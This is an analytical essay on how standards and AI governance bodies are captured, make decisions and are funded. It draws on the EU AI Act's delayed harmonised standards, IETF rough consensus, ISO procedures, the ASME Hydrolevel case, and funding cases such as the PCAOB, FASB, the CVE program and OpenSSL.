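One group of members can capture a body slowly, through habit and shared assumptions, or within hours, by packing it with its supporters. The usual protection is a balance rule, which prevents any single interest group from holding a controlling share of the votes. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards developers, normally expects no group to make up more than a third of a committee that writes safety standards.

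A one-third limit would not have saved plastic conduit, however, because the steel side's 230 votes were only 29% of the 784 cast. Allowing one vote for each company and its affiliates would have worked much better, because it would have reduced most of Allied's 155 recruits to a single vote. An earlier deadline for joining, such as the day the NFPA published the proposal, would also have worked much better.

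Voting by country also defeats this tactic, because each country has one vote however many sales agents join. Companies can still pack the national committee that decides a country's position, as they did in Sweden. ISO/IEC makes national bodies responsible for taking account of all relevant interests at home, but this general duty is much easier to satisfy than a limit on each group's votes, so the balance rule needs to apply inside the national committee.

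Countries that upgrade their status just before a ballot are a simpler problem. A body can close the list of voters when it first circulates a draft, though this excludes some latecomers with a real interest.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The delayed standards for the EU's AI Act come mainly from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC. According to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*, more than 1,000 experts take part, more than in any other CEN-CENELEC technical committee. By November 2025 the committee had 40 standards published or in progress, and it intended 31 of them to be harmonised standards.

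The experts come from universities, civil society and industry, including many from the largest technology companies. Hennessy and Mügge report complaints from civil society groups that the process lacks transparency and that those companies have co-opted it. One of the critics, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members in early 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, while a small minority came from civil society.

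JTC 21 works through national standards bodies, which cast the formal votes on its standards, so the number of experts taking part does not show how votes are distributed. Since 2022, EU law has also required that only national bodies' delegates make the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission. This change mattered most for ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies are members in their own right.

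Because national bodies cast the votes, companies can't outvote everyone else, but they can still influence what a standard says. Experts write the text that national bodies vote on, and a multinational company can have staff on several national committees at once. Hennessy and Mügge also note that some people sit on both JTC 21 and its ISO/IEC counterpart, and about 20 of the international committee's projects contribute to the European harmonised standards. A company with enough staff can therefore argue for the same wording in both committees.

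Standards bodies also face questions that are not technical. A standard on bias in systems that screen job applicants, for example, has to settle how much bias is acceptable. Hennessy and Mügge consider this an ethical question beyond the expertise of standards bodies. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, similarly warns that lawmakers are handing such decisions to opaque and sometimes captured technical bodies.

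The European Commission has responded by taking an unusually active part in JTC 21's working groups, especially on fundamental rights, according to Hennessy and Mügge, whose account draws partly on ten off-the-record interviews. This gives the public interest a well-staffed advocate, but it also weakens the claim that the standards come from an independent private process.

### Seats without influence

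Civil society groups can have many seats and still gain little from them. Large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and campaigners. Non-profits came to outnumber companies among its members, so by that measure it was better balanced than JTC 21.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically, and that the role for groups like itself was shrinking. This was one member's judgment, and influence on a company's private decisions is hard for an outsider to see. But the Partnership's recommendations didn't bind anyone, and a balance rule does little for civil society unless the votes have practical effect.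 Corporate members could ignore a report that a majority supported, whereas a narrow majority at the NFPA could keep a product out of most American buildings.

### Expertise and balance

The people who know most about AI work for the companies that the rules would restrain. Frontier developers know how they trained their models, which safeguards failed in testing and what a proposed test would cost to run, and much of this is confidential. Without their engineers, a committee could easily write a test that is impossible to carry out or that every model passes. But if those engineers dominate the committee, they could deliberately write a test that every model passes.

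A governance body can draw on companies' expertise without giving them control by separating drafting from voting. ISO and the IEC do this to some extent. Experts in a working group, who are supposed to act in a personal capacity, draft the text, and national bodies then vote on it. An AI body could let company engineers draft and explain a standard, while a balanced committee decides whether to adopt it. FINRA applies a related idea to its board, which includes both industry and public governors.

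The people who draft a standard also choose what the voters have to decide. If the draft says a model must resist 95% of attempts to extract instructions for a weapon, a voter without technical help can't tell whether that is demanding or trivial. ISO/IEC encourages national bodies to abstain when they lack expert input. This is sensible, but abstentions don't count, so the decision is left to those who feel confident, as companies with a product at stake usually do. Balance therefore requires paying for independent experts and giving them access to confidential test results.

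A governance body that limits each company's votes needs to decide whether an investor and the company it part-owns count as one. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. The same question arises for academics who receive money or computing power from a developer.

Developers may also refuse to join a body in which others can outvote them. Jankovic observes that those who stay out of global AI agreements are generally no worse off than those who sign. Leaving the NFPA would not have helped the steel-conduit makers if they had lost the vote, because cities would have gone on enforcing its Code. But a frontier developer that loses a vote on a voluntary safety standard can leave and release its model anyway, unless a law or its largest customers require it to meet the standard.

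## Decision procedures: consensus, appeals and speed

Most standards bodies try to decide by consensus, and they have good reason to, because members who are outvoted can leave. ISO/IEC defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

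A committee that decides by consensus must answer serious objections, but it can proceed even if the objectors reject the answer. By contrast, a unanimity rule lets one member block a standard, and majority voting lets 51 members ignore 49 without giving a reason. Under ISO/IEC's rules, sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leaders must hear the objectors and try in good faith to resolve the dispute. If they fail, they can record the opposition and continue.

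The leaders also decide whether the objectors are an "important part" of the interests concerned, which gives them considerable power. Mueller and Yoo imagine a body in which civil society groups make up 15% of participants and most of them oppose a draft. The chair could still find consensus if nearly everyone else supports the draft and has made a genuine effort to address the objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each class of participants, which would prevent this but also let each class block a standard.

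### How the Internet Engineering Task Force decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) works mainly through open mailing lists, where anyone can propose or criticize a draft. Participants speak for themselves even when an employer pays for their time. The IETF has no members and so no list of voters, which is why its working groups decide by what it calls rough consensus.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) says that a chair looking for consensus should ask whether anyone can't live with format A, and why. Asking "Is everyone OK with format A?" invites complaints from people who merely prefer format B. The group then examines each reason. It may change the draft, persuade the objector, or conclude that the flaw is real but not worth fixing. In the last case, the chair can declare rough consensus over the objection, provided the group has properly considered it.

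At meetings, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum instead of raising hands. A hum shows roughly where support lies without producing a count that people could mistake for a result. Resnick recommends humming to decide which option to discuss first, not to end the discussion.

The number of supporters can matter little. In one of Resnick's examples, 100 people endorse a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another, a handful of experts settle on a well-tested algorithm, and a colleague who prefers a different one recruits 100 people to object. If the chair asks the recruits for new technical information and they offer none, the chair can declare rough consensus with five people in favor and 100 against.

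This is a much better defense against packing than any deadline for joining. It would have given little weight to the recruits at the steel-conduit vote, though the steel makers' evidence about fires would still have needed an answer. But it relies heavily on the chair, who often works for a company with an interest in the outcome. Resnick called the case of five against 100 probably the hardest decision a chair could face, and complained that many IETF groups had slipped into treating hums as votes.

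The IETF also wants evidence that a design works, which its participants call "running code". To reach the highest level, Internet Standard, a specification must be widely used and have at least two independent implementations that work together. The requirement is looser at the level below, Proposed Standard, where many important protocols remain for years.

Mueller and Yoo credit this practical approach with the IETF's victory over ISO in the late 1980s and early 1990s. ISO had designed a complete set of network standards, Open Systems Interconnection, before anyone had built much of it. Many governments backed the design, but it proved too complicated, and the IETF's tested protocols became the basis of the internet. An AI body could likewise have two independent laboratories run a proposed safety test on several models, and adopt the test only if their results agreed.

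In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a participant who thinks a working group chair has made a mistake can appeal to the chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. A technical error is a valid ground for appeal. The trustees of the Internet Society hear a further appeal only if someone claims that the IETF's rules are themselves unfair.

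A lottery helps keep companies from choosing the people who hear these appeals. Each year the IETF randomly draws the ten voting members of its nominating committee from volunteers who have recently participated in its work, using public random numbers so that anyone can check the draw. No more than two of the ten may share an employer, though a company can improve its chances of getting those seats by encouraging eligible staff to volunteer. The committee interviews candidates and fills vacant seats on the steering group and the architecture board, subject to confirmation by another body.

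### ISO's stages and ANSI's due process

ISO and the IEC use a more formal sequence, set out in their *Directives*:

| Stage | What happens | Usual ballot or comment period |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating countries decide whether to start, and several must promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | None |
| Committee | Countries comment on successive drafts until the chair finds consensus | 8 weeks per draft |
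| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

With a single committee draft, these periods add up to 44 weeks. A project usually takes much longer because experts need time to write the text and respond to comments, so shorter ballots would save only part of the time. The default path takes up to 36 months, according to the Standards Norway course *Opplæringstrinn II*. ISO/IEC cancels a project that hasn't reached the approval stage by then, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

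The chair's judgment of consensus matters most at the committee stage. In the final ballots, ISO's two voting thresholds decide the result, and sustained opposition no longer has special status.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) *Essential Requirements* sets the procedure for the US standards developers that ANSI accredits. A developer must announce its project, admit anyone with a direct and material interest, keep the voting group balanced and invite public comment. It must consider every objection and reply in writing with reasons. If the objector isn't satisfied, the developer sends the objection and its reply to the voters, who can change their votes. It must also tell the objector how to appeal, first within the developer's organization and then to ANSI.

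ANSI calls this due process. Its reviewers check whether the developer followed the procedure, not whether the standard is technically sound. A committee could therefore reply thoroughly to every critic and still adopt a safety test that any model would pass.

### The boiler-code letter

Procedure also has legal consequences, as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) learned from *ASME v. Hydrolevel Corp.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982. ASME's boiler safety code, which most states had written into law, required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, to prevent an explosion. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay.

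John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chair of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chair, T. R. Hardin, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin. The code did not prohibit a time delay, but Hardin's reply suggested that one would make the device unsafe. A staff member sent the reply on ASME stationery. ASME treated it as unofficial, so the full committee never reviewed it. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

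Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court held ASME liable anyway, by six votes to three, because its volunteers had acted with apparent authority, meaning that customers had good reason to believe the letter expressed ASME's position. The majority reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse and that liability would encourage it to do so. Here the standards body itself had to pay, whereas the defendant in the steel-conduit case six years later was the company that had manipulated the process.

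A body can undermine an excellent procedure for writing a standard by issuing a careless letter about what the standard means. AI companies would have many questions about what a standard requires, such as whether a competitor's cheaper testing method is good enough. The people who answer should have no stake in the result, a second reviewer should check their work, and the body should publish the answer so that the competitor can challenge it.

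The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gave standards bodies another reason to follow careful procedures. A body can limit its antitrust liability to actual damages instead of triple damages if it notifies the government and its procedures provide openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The protection doesn't cover companies that use the body to harm a competitor.

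### Europe's late AI standards

These safeguards take time, and the EU made its AI Act depend on standards that did not yet exist. The dates below come mainly from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
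| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the original deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| Mid-2026 | EU legislators adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The first of the standards appears, on quality management |

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. One of its stated reasons was the missing standards, most of which were still in development in October.

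The original deadline of 23 months was probably unrealistic, since the average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission also made its request 14 months before the final Act appeared, so the experts began work on standards for a law that was still changing. The first standard took 41 months, which is faster than the European average but still slow for AI.

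Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes in the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't change. People who think the Act demands too little can object that the delay leaves those systems without the planned safeguards for another 12 to 16 months.

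Harmonised standards for general-purpose models, including those built by frontier developers, are further behind. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

The same month, the Commission proposed to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, accept outside specifications under certain conditions, let companies use interim documents to show compliance, and bring in other standards organizations for urgent or specialized work. It would also strengthen the duty to include small companies, academics and civil society, which could slow committees down again. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal.

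Complaints about the process concern transparency as well as speed. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho sought more openness in how the standards organizations develop EU standards for AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What 50 standards experts said

Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi of Oxford University asked people who write and use standards whether the usual procedures can cope with advanced AI. Their paper, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, draws on 50 interviews with experts from governments, companies, standards bodies and competitors to those bodies, such as industry consortia. It uses fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as its test case.

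The interviewees generally thought international standards could help, and praised the reputation of the established bodies, but said few companies had adopted the existing AI standards. They also doubted that technical committees could settle ethical questions for the whole world. One pointed out that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring, which compares the selection rates of different groups, would be illegal to apply in Britain. Rough consensus would not solve this problem, because engineers can't test an ethical answer the way they can test a protocol.

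Taking part was also difficult. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. Yet some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent and preferred to work through faster, less formal organizations.

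Efforts to include more people brought in many newcomers who could not attend consistently, so others joined partway through and reopened questions that the committee had almost settled. Paying people to attend throughout would address this better than inviting more of them. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from poorer countries.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well. They think consortia and government AI safety institutes should write the detailed specifications for newer problems, in partnership with the standards bodies. ISO funded the research, and many interviewees had a professional interest in the subject. The study also covers only fairness, which Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge is not representative of all AI governance.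 Fairness depends unusually heavily on values, so the findings about speed probably apply more readily to tests for dangerous capabilities than the findings about ethics do.

### Are consensus bodies too slow for AI?

The case against using consensus bodies for frontier AI has four premises:

1. Frontier AI changes substantially within months.
2. A consensus body needs years to publish a standard.
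3. Once published, the standard stays the same for years.
4. A standard written for older models does little to make new ones safe.

If all four hold, somebody else should write the safety rules.

AI changes within months, so rules with specific numbers can quickly become outdated. Mueller and Yoo give the example of a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A few months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with much less computing power. But other safety measures change more slowly. A company will still need to control access to its models, investigate incidents and decide who can stop a release.

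Management standards, also called process standards, cover this kind of work. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organization, for which Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business both hold certificates. But a company can follow a sensible process and still release a dangerous model. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares international risk standards with the safety frameworks that frontier developers write for themselves. It found that the standards were systematic but often abstract, while the companies' frameworks named particular dangers and thresholds but often didn't explain why a threshold was in the right place. A process standard could at least require companies to explain their thresholds.

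Consensus bodies don't always need years to publish a document. ISO/IEC can skip the full enquiry stage and publish a Technical Specification on a subject that is still developing if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot, and can be a document that an outside organization has already written. It expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

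Roberts and Ziosi consider even these routes slow compared with the pace of AI development, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes capture easier. A consortium of developers could write a specification and submit it for an eight-week vote by countries with few experts of their own. The risk is smaller if the specification expires quickly and no law refers to it.

Fort notes that revisions to a published standard typically come every five years, but that a committee can begin one whenever it chooses. Changing a standard is still difficult because a revision goes through most of the same stages as the original.

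A committee can update test methods faster if it keeps them outside the standard's text. The standard might require a developer to test each new model for the ability to help with a cyberattack, using whichever tests are currently on a separate list. A technical group could then replace an outdated test in weeks without reopening the standard. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, already publishes benchmarks that could serve this purpose, and it has a formal link to ISO/IEC's AI committee. Roberts and Ziosi found that links with government AI safety institutes, which also develop tests, appeared weak.

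Whoever maintains the list would have much of the power, since an easy test makes a strict standard meaningless. That group would need conflict-of-interest rules, a duty to publish its reasons for each change, and a quick appeals process. It could make urgent changes immediately and hear objections afterwards, but each of these changes would lapse after a few months unless a balanced committee confirmed it.

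A premature standard can be worse than none if it gives people false confidence, though an outdated one may still be better than none. Some delay is therefore useful because it gives researchers time to find out whether a test works. Legislation isn't obviously faster than standard-setting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared, and the final text was published in 2024.

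The argument is strongest against a system in which nothing happens until the committee finishes. A company that would rather have no rule can then benefit from every unresolved objection, whether or not it made the objection in good faith. There is no good evidence that companies deliberately delayed Europe's AI standards, but the delay helped postpone their legal duties. A fallback rule that takes effect on a fixed date gives companies that dislike it a reason to help the committee finish on time. As a fallback, EU law lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" when suitable standards are not available, and the October proposal would clarify when it can use them.

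## Funding: who pays and what the payer can demand

Independent experts, careful appeals and up-to-date tests all cost money. A funder can influence a body without a seat or a vote, because the staff know the funder could stop paying. This influence is greatest when one funder provides much of the income, can withdraw it at will and is subject to the body's rules.

| Source of income | How it works | What the payer can do |
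|---|---|---|
| Selling documents | Readers buy copies of standards | One buyer has little influence, but the body has a reason to keep its standards behind a paywall |
| Membership dues | Members pay an annual fee, often scaled to their size | Leave, or threaten to |
| Compulsory levy | The law requires firms to pay | Lobby whoever approves the budget |
| Government contract | An agency buys a service for a fixed term | Set the terms, or decline to renew |
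| Endowment | The body lives on investments or on a business it owns | Nobody can withdraw the money, but the body depends on the value of its assets |
| Donations | Companies, foundations or individuals give, often for a named project | Choose the projects, or stop giving |

Most organizations combine several of these funding sources. The Internet Society, for example, helps pay for the IETF largely with income from the .org registry, which is one reason the proposed sale of the registry mattered to engineers as well as charities. Some bodies, such as UL Solutions, also charge for testing.

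### Who pays four existing organizations

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of US listed companies, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules those companies follow. The IFRS Foundation oversees the equivalent rules for much of the rest of the world. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number.

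The PCAOB figures below come from Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) and the FASB figures from CFO Dive. The IFRS total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026), and the value of the CVE contract from CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*.

| Organization | Amount | Where it comes from |
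|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, 2026 budget | $362.1 million | $280.3 million from listed companies, $25.7 million from brokers and dealers, and $56.1 million from other sources, including money carried over |
| FASB, 2026 budget | $55.3 million | About $29 million from a compulsory fee on listed companies, and about $26 million from its parent foundation's other income and reserves |
| IFRS Foundation, 2025 income | £66 million | Contributions from countries and companies, and sales of publications and licenses |
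| CVE program, whole contract | $57.8 million | One US government agency |

The IFRS Foundation can't compel anyone to pay. It returned to a surplus in 2025 after cutting costs, but its income fell by £2 million and it acknowledged that it needs a new funding model. Part of the improvement was temporary, since the IFRS Foundation (2026) attributed it partly to the timing of some countries' contributions and to spending postponed until 2026. FINRA, whose members must pay to stay in business, was much better off financially. Its board approved two rebates to member firms in 2025, worth $150 million in total (FINRA, 2026).

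### When the largest payer leaves

Suppose two AI safety bodies each spend $50 million a year on 100 staff and hold $25 million in reserve. The first gets $30 million from one company and $1 million from each of 20 others. The second collects a levy of $500,000 from each of 100 companies. These numbers are invented.

| After the largest payer leaves | One dominant payer | Levy on 100 payers |
|---|---|---|
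| Lost income | $30 million (60%) | $0.5 million (1%) |
| Staff the body can still afford | 40 | 99 |
| Time the reserve would cover the gap | 10 months | 50 years |
| Increase needed from each remaining payer | $1.5 million (150%) | About $5,050 (1%) |

The dominant payer can benefit from this without leaving. If the first body's director knows that 60 jobs depend on one company, the director may soften a test after only a hint from that company.

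Most levies charge larger firms more, so assuming equal shares makes the levy look safer than it would be. If one company owed 20% of the levy and left, the second body would lose $10 million and 20 staff. But a company can't escape a levy by resigning its membership. It would have to close, move out of the law's reach or get the law changed.

### How FASB got a compulsory fee

For its first three decades, FASB relied on selling publications and on voluntary contributions, many of them from companies and accounting firms with a stake in its rules. In the 1990s it proposed to make companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have lowered their reported profits. Companies and Congress fiercely opposed the proposal, and in 1995 FASB settled for letting companies disclose the cost in a footnote. It is hard to say how much FASB's dependence on contributions mattered, because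 the threat from Congress might have been enough on its own to make it back down.

A 2001 email is better evidence of what a donor might expect. The forerunner of the IFRS Foundation had asked for $500,000 over five years from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal later in 2001. In the email, Enron's lead auditor told a colleague that the company wanted to know whether donating would give it any formal or informal access to the rule-making process.

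Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 109 lets a recognized accounting standard-setter cover its whole budget with an annual fee on listed companies, according to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025). Companies pay according to their market value, and the SEC reviews the fee each year. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million, CFO Dive reported. The average was about $4,900, though the largest companies paid much more.

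In 2004 FASB finally required companies to expense stock options, even though the House of Representatives had voted 312 to 111 for a bill to restrict the rule. The Senate never passed it. Secure funding may have made FASB more willing to resist pressure, but the Enron scandal had also made it harder for companies to argue for accounting rules that flattered their results. The fee didn't protect FASB from Congress. At a hearing in March 2009, during the financial crisis, lawmakers threatened to legislate if FASB didn't relax its rules on valuing assets at market prices, and FASB relaxed them three weeks later.

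A levy also gives power to whoever approves the budget. In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4% and its fee by 18.4%. The same decision cut board members' pay by 42% and the chair's by 52%, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget* (2026). King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins called this oversight a crucial check on the PCAOB's authority and compared the fee to a tax. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that the SEC wanted the PCAOB to "do less with less". He said the cuts could lead to fewer inspections and make it harder to match private-sector pay.

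Atkins has a point, because companies that can't refuse to pay need someone to limit what they are charged. But an administration that disliked AI safety rules could use the same power over fees to stop a body from enforcing the rules, even without repealing them.

An industry-funded body can still be subject to the federal budget process. The White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though its money comes from companies. The SEC put the amount withheld for 2026 at $20.6 million, or 5.7%. The PCAOB gets withheld money back the following year, so the cuts mostly delay its spending, but a new safety body might not have enough reserves to wait.

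### The CVE program and its single customer

Security companies, software makers and governments around the world use CVE numbers to make sure they are discussing the same security flaw. MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, runs the CVE program for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its funding would lapse the next day. Late that night, CISA extended the contract by 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

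Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, later called the near-lapse a "workflow issue" with contract paperwork and said the agency had never shown any intent to stop paying, according to CPO Magazine. If he is right, the episode is more worrying in one respect, because a single funder can endanger a worldwide service by accident.

Hours before CISA made the extension public, some members of the CVE board announced a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the program and end its dependence on one government. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched a separate identification system, and the security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case MITRE stopped issuing them. CISA ruled out privatizing the program.

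By March 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to sources in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the program no longer competed for leftover money and had a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a co-founder of the CVE Foundation, called this a huge change, and the Foundation began to reconsider its plans. But MITRE has refused to show the contract to a board member who repeatedly asked for it, so the board doesn't know what CISA is paying for or how it will measure success.

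The CVE board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions. CISA holds only 3 of the board's 24 seats, but it has outsized influence because it pays for everything, according to the security company runZero (2026). Its vice president Tod Beardsley sits on the board and used to work at CISA.

An amendment to the annual US defense bill would have made this influence official. It would have put CISA in charge of the program, reduced the board to at most 15 members and let CISA's director appoint the rotating members. In return, money for the program would no longer have expired at the end of each fiscal year, and CISA could have accepted voluntary foreign funds. Beardsley liked much of the proposal, including the real authority it gave the board, but worried that explicit US control might drive other countries to build their own systems.

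On June 30 the House rejected the rule for debating the defense bill, so it didn't vote on the amendment (runZero). In August officials warned that rigid rules could make the program less adaptable (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data. Outside experts were skeptical, partly because CISA hadn't released the baseline figures needed to tell whether the data was improving (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). The program's funding looks safer than it did in April 2025, but it still depends on the same customer.

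### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL had the opposite problem, because almost nobody paid for it. It is free software that encrypts internet connections, and by 2014 a large share of web servers relied on it. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Consulting contracts brought in more, but those customers paid for work they wanted done, which rarely included reviewing old code. Only one developer worked on OpenSSL full time.

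In April 2014 security researchers revealed a flaw in OpenSSL that they named Heartbleed. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for a copy. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't verify. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years.

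Better funding might not have prevented this, since an experienced OpenSSL developer had reviewed the faulty code before accepting it. But one full-time developer could not systematically check software of that size. Every company that used OpenSSL benefited from its upkeep whether or not it contributed, so each could leave the cost to the others. Within weeks of Heartbleed, companies including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft each pledged at least $100,000 a year, which they could easily have afforded earlier, to a new fund for neglected software. The fund helped pay for full-time OpenSSL developers.

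Shared tests for dangerous AI capabilities could be neglected in the same way. Every developer would benefit from a good public test, but a company that paid for one would also help its competitors.

### Selling standards that have legal effect

A standards body that sells its documents need not depend on a large payer, but courts have made this income less secure. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sold them.

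The EU Court of Justice overturned the refusal in March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people's need to know the law created an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court didn't decide whether copyright can protect such standards, and it didn't order standards bodies to stop selling them. But companies have less reason to buy a document if they can get it free from the Commission. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that governments had incorporated into law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

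This affects AI directly, because JTC 21 intends most of its standards to become harmonised ones. Free access would help small developers, researchers and anyone else who wants to check what a company has promised, but it would reduce the income of the national bodies that sell European standards. If large companies made up the loss through higher dues or sponsorship, they would have more influence over the people who write the standards.

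### An identifier for AI scientists

A registry can publish everything for free if its main users agree to pay for it. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes this arrangement for a registry to identify AI systems that write scientific papers. The registry would follow the example of ORCID, a non-profit that has issued more than 25 million identifiers to human researchers. Each AI system would have a public record naming its underlying model and a human operator, so that a journal would know whom to contact if the system published fabricated data. Operators would have to prove their identity with their own ORCID number.

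A non-profit would run the registry under a board drawn from publishers, preprint servers, databases, universities, AI developers and research integrity organizations. Publishers, universities and other institutions would pay annual membership fees, and anyone could search the records for free.

The proposal sets no fees, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the registry costs $600,000 a year:

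| Members | Annual fee | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 150 universities | $2,000 | $300,000 |
| 20 publishers | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 databases | $25,000 | $100,000 |

The largest payer would supply about 4% of the income, and losing all four databases would reduce it by a sixth. AI developers would be represented on the board, but the registry wouldn't need their money. The people who register AI systems wouldn't pay either, so the non-profit could discipline a dishonest operator without losing income.

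Vidal and Monperrus also want the software and data to be open, which would let another organization copy the registry if its owner failed or came under a payer's control. The CVE program's users had to improvise this protection.

A university could use the free records and leave others to pay. ORCID reduces this problem by reserving some technical services for members, but it still needed outside money in its early years. The identifier would also have little effect until journals required it, since an operator who wants to pass off an AI system as a person has no reason to register.

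### Paying for an AI safety body

A registry is cheap to run, but a body that tests frontier models is expensive because it has to compete for staff with the companies that build them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the benchmark pay for a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, FASB's entire budget would pay for 55 engineers, with nothing left for computing power or secure offices.

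Company contributions would be the quickest way to raise the $100 million. If the Frontier Model Forum's six members split it equally, each would owe about $17 million, which they could easily afford. But each could then withhold a sixth of the income, and a test that embarrassed two of them could put a third of the budget at risk. Contracts could reduce this risk by committing each company in advance to several years of payments, with no right to choose which projects the money supports.

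Thomas's alternative is **a levy on computing providers**, who would pass the cost on to their customers, so users of foreign and open-weight models running on US infrastructure would contribute too. The body would set its own budget, subject to its government supervisor's approval, and the law would set a minimum and maximum levy as a percentage of spending on computing. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million for every $100 billion spent.

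Thomas argues that the levy would dilute any single developer's financial leverage. That holds for a developer that mainly rents its computing power, but less so for Google, which is both a large provider and a frontier developer. Amazon and Microsoft, also among the largest providers, have stakes in developers. The law would also have to count the computing power in companies' own data centers, or the levy would favor companies that own rather than rent. Customers with no connection to frontier AI, such as a hospital storing its records, could fairly object to paying unless the levy covered only chips used for AI.

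The minimum levy is the most valuable part of this design because it would stop a hostile supervisor from cutting the levy to almost nothing. The law would also need to guarantee that the body could spend what it collected. All of this would require legislation from Congress.

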